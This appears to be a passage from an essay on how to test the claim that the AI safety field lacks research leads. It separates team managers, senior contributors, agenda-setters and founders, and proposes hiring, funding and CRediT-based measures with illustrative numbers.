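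Researchers almost never sit idle. A group without a direction will extend its last paper or copy a popular method, and will look busy from outside. Counting idle researchers would therefore miss most of the problem. One alternative is to ask each group which project it would start tomorrow if it had another researcher, then have outside researchers judge whether that project is worth doing. Rohin Shah's team at Google DeepMind could presumably have listed many. A group that repeatedly has no good answer is much better evidence of a missing agenda-setter than idle researchers are.

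The outside researchers might share the group's mistakes. If the whole field is pursuing the wrong questions, every group will have a long list of projects and every reviewer will approve it. This measure can't test for that possibility, which is one of the better reasons to want new agendas. Unspent money is also ambiguous, because a group may be waiting for computing equipment, visas or a funder's permission to change its plans.

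Nobody can apply for a post at an organization that doesn't exist, so the closest equivalent to a vacancy for founders is money that funders have set aside for new organizations and can't spend. If a funder reserves $20 million for this purpose, advertises it widely, and a year later has found good uses for only $8 million, founders may be scarce.

The funder might also have had too few grantmakers to read the applications, which seems a serious possibility in a field with so few of them. So it should report how many applications it assessed, how many met its standard, and how long it took to decide. Many unread applications would suggest that the shortage was of grantmakers. The measure also fails when funders don't keep a separate budget for new organizations, or when a sudden increase in donations makes any number of founders look small.

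Spending all the money doesn't prove that there are enough founders either, because a funder under pressure to spend can support weak ones. So the standard has to be public before applications arrive, and it would be worth checking two years later how many of the new organizations still exist and have produced something useful.

### What author contributions could add

Hiring data shows which posts employers fill, but not what work each person then does. The Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT), a standard list of 14 kinds of contribution to a research paper, could supply some of that information. The American National Standards Institute approved it in January 2022 (NISO, 2022). Journals can use it to state what each author did, and authors can also mark each contribution as lead, equal or supporting (Dublin Core).

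NISO's *CRediT role descriptors* separates several things that "research lead" runs together:

| CRediT contribution | What it covers | Closest role | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Ideas and overarching research goals | Agenda-setter | May concern only one paper |
| Supervision | Oversight, leadership and mentorship | Team manager | Leaves out pay, promotion and hiring |
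| Investigation | Carrying out experiments or collecting evidence | Senior individual contributor | Doesn't record how much help the person needed |
| Funding acquisition | Getting money for the project behind the paper | Organization founder | A professor with one grant also qualifies |

If enough AI safety papers carried these statements, someone could count how often the same person leads both conceptualization and supervision. Suppose that across 200 papers, 60 people led conceptualization, 50 led supervision, and 45 did both at least once. Ninety percent of supervisors would also have led conceptualization, so the field would rarely divide the two jobs between people. This could be because dividing them works badly, or because few groups have tried.

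Contribution statements might also help employers find people. A junior researcher who led conceptualization on four connected papers could become an agenda-setter, even if a famous supervisor's name comes last on each. Someone who has led supervision for authors at several institutions may be ready to manage a team.

But CRediT would miss a lot of the relevant work. An author who thought of one clever experiment and an author who planned the next five years of research both get credit for conceptualization. A founder who raised the money for an organization may not be an author on any of its papers. Companies don't publish much of their safety work, and a manager who stopped a bad project has no paper to be credited on. Authors also describe their own contributions, so a junior researcher may be reluctant to leave the head of the group off the list.

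CRediT's main limitation is that it records only people who already do the work. It could show that 50 people supervised AI safety papers last year, but not whether employers wanted 50 or 100. It could help estimate supply, but showing a shortage would also require hiring data.

### "The field lacks research leads" as four claims

Adding all six details splits the original claim into four. The numbers are illustrative, though the salary range for managers and agenda-setters matches what FAR.AI offered its research lead in 2026.

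- **Team managers.** In 2027, AI safety nonprofits with 10 to 30 staff, offering $170,000 to $270,000, will want more research supervisors than they can find. A suitable person has supervised at least two researchers for a year and can spot the flaws in a sample experiment. The claim is false if these nonprofits fill at least 80% of such posts within four months and turn away fewer than one in ten qualified juniors for lack of a supervisor.
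- **Senior individual contributors.** In 2027, nonprofits that test AI models, offering $250,000 to $500,000, will want more experienced researchers than they can find. A suitable person has finished two difficult projects without supervision and passes a paid two-week trial. The claim is false if the nonprofits fill at least 80% of these posts within four months, and their pay rises no faster than pay for similar machine learning jobs elsewhere.
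- **Agenda-setters.** In 2027, independent groups with at least five researchers and a year's money in hand, offering $170,000 to $270,000, will want more people who can choose a direction than they can find. A suitable person has written a multi-year agenda that most of a panel of outside researchers would fund. The claim is false if, every quarter, at least 90% of the groups can name a project they would start at once with another researcher, and the panel agrees that it is worth doing.
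- **Organization founders.** In 2027, funders that have set aside $50 million for new AI safety research organizations, and will pay founders up to $200,000 a year, will find too few who meet their published standard. The claim is false if the funders commit at least 90% of the money to founders who meet it by the end of the year.

The first claim could be true even if the other three are false.

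Failing the test would be stronger evidence against the shortage claim than passing it would be in favor. If the nonprofits filled only 60% of their management posts in time, the cause could be a lack of managers or an unusually slow hiring process. Records of how long employers spent waiting and deciding would help to distinguish these causes.

AI safety is also small enough for chance to affect the result. Suppose the nonprofits open 15 management posts, so the threshold is 12. Even if each post had an 80% chance of being filled in time, independently of the others, they would fill fewer than 12 about 35% of the time. Combining two years of data would help, but it would delay the answer in a field that changes quickly. Employers could at least avoid relying on one organization's bad year by reporting their results together.

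### When employers want a combination

Some people combine roles, and some employers, such as FAR.AI, need them to. In that case, the claim should be about the combination. For example, someone could claim that in 2027, nonprofits offering $170,000 to $270,000 will not find as many people as they want who can both set an agenda and manage a team. Only people who meet both standards then count, and the claim is false if employers fill at least 80% of the combined posts within four months.

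Counting the people who could set agendas and the people who could manage separately doesn't show how many could do both. In the invented field of 100 researchers, where 30 could set agendas and 25 could manage, anywhere from none to 25 might be able to do both. Finding the number requires assessing the same people against both standards.

Whoever makes the claim also has to name the combination of roles before seeing the data. Four roles allow 15 possible claims, four about single roles and 11 about combinations of two or more. Anyone who looks through all 15 afterward has a good chance of finding a role or combination that seems to be in short supply.

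Employers should also say why two people couldn't share the work. If they say the reason is money, a funder can test that by offering a second salary to some of the organizations that have failed to fill the combined job for four months. If most of them then quickly hire an agenda-setter and a team manager, people who can do both jobs would still be scarce, but paying the second salary might be cheaper than spending years training someone to do both.
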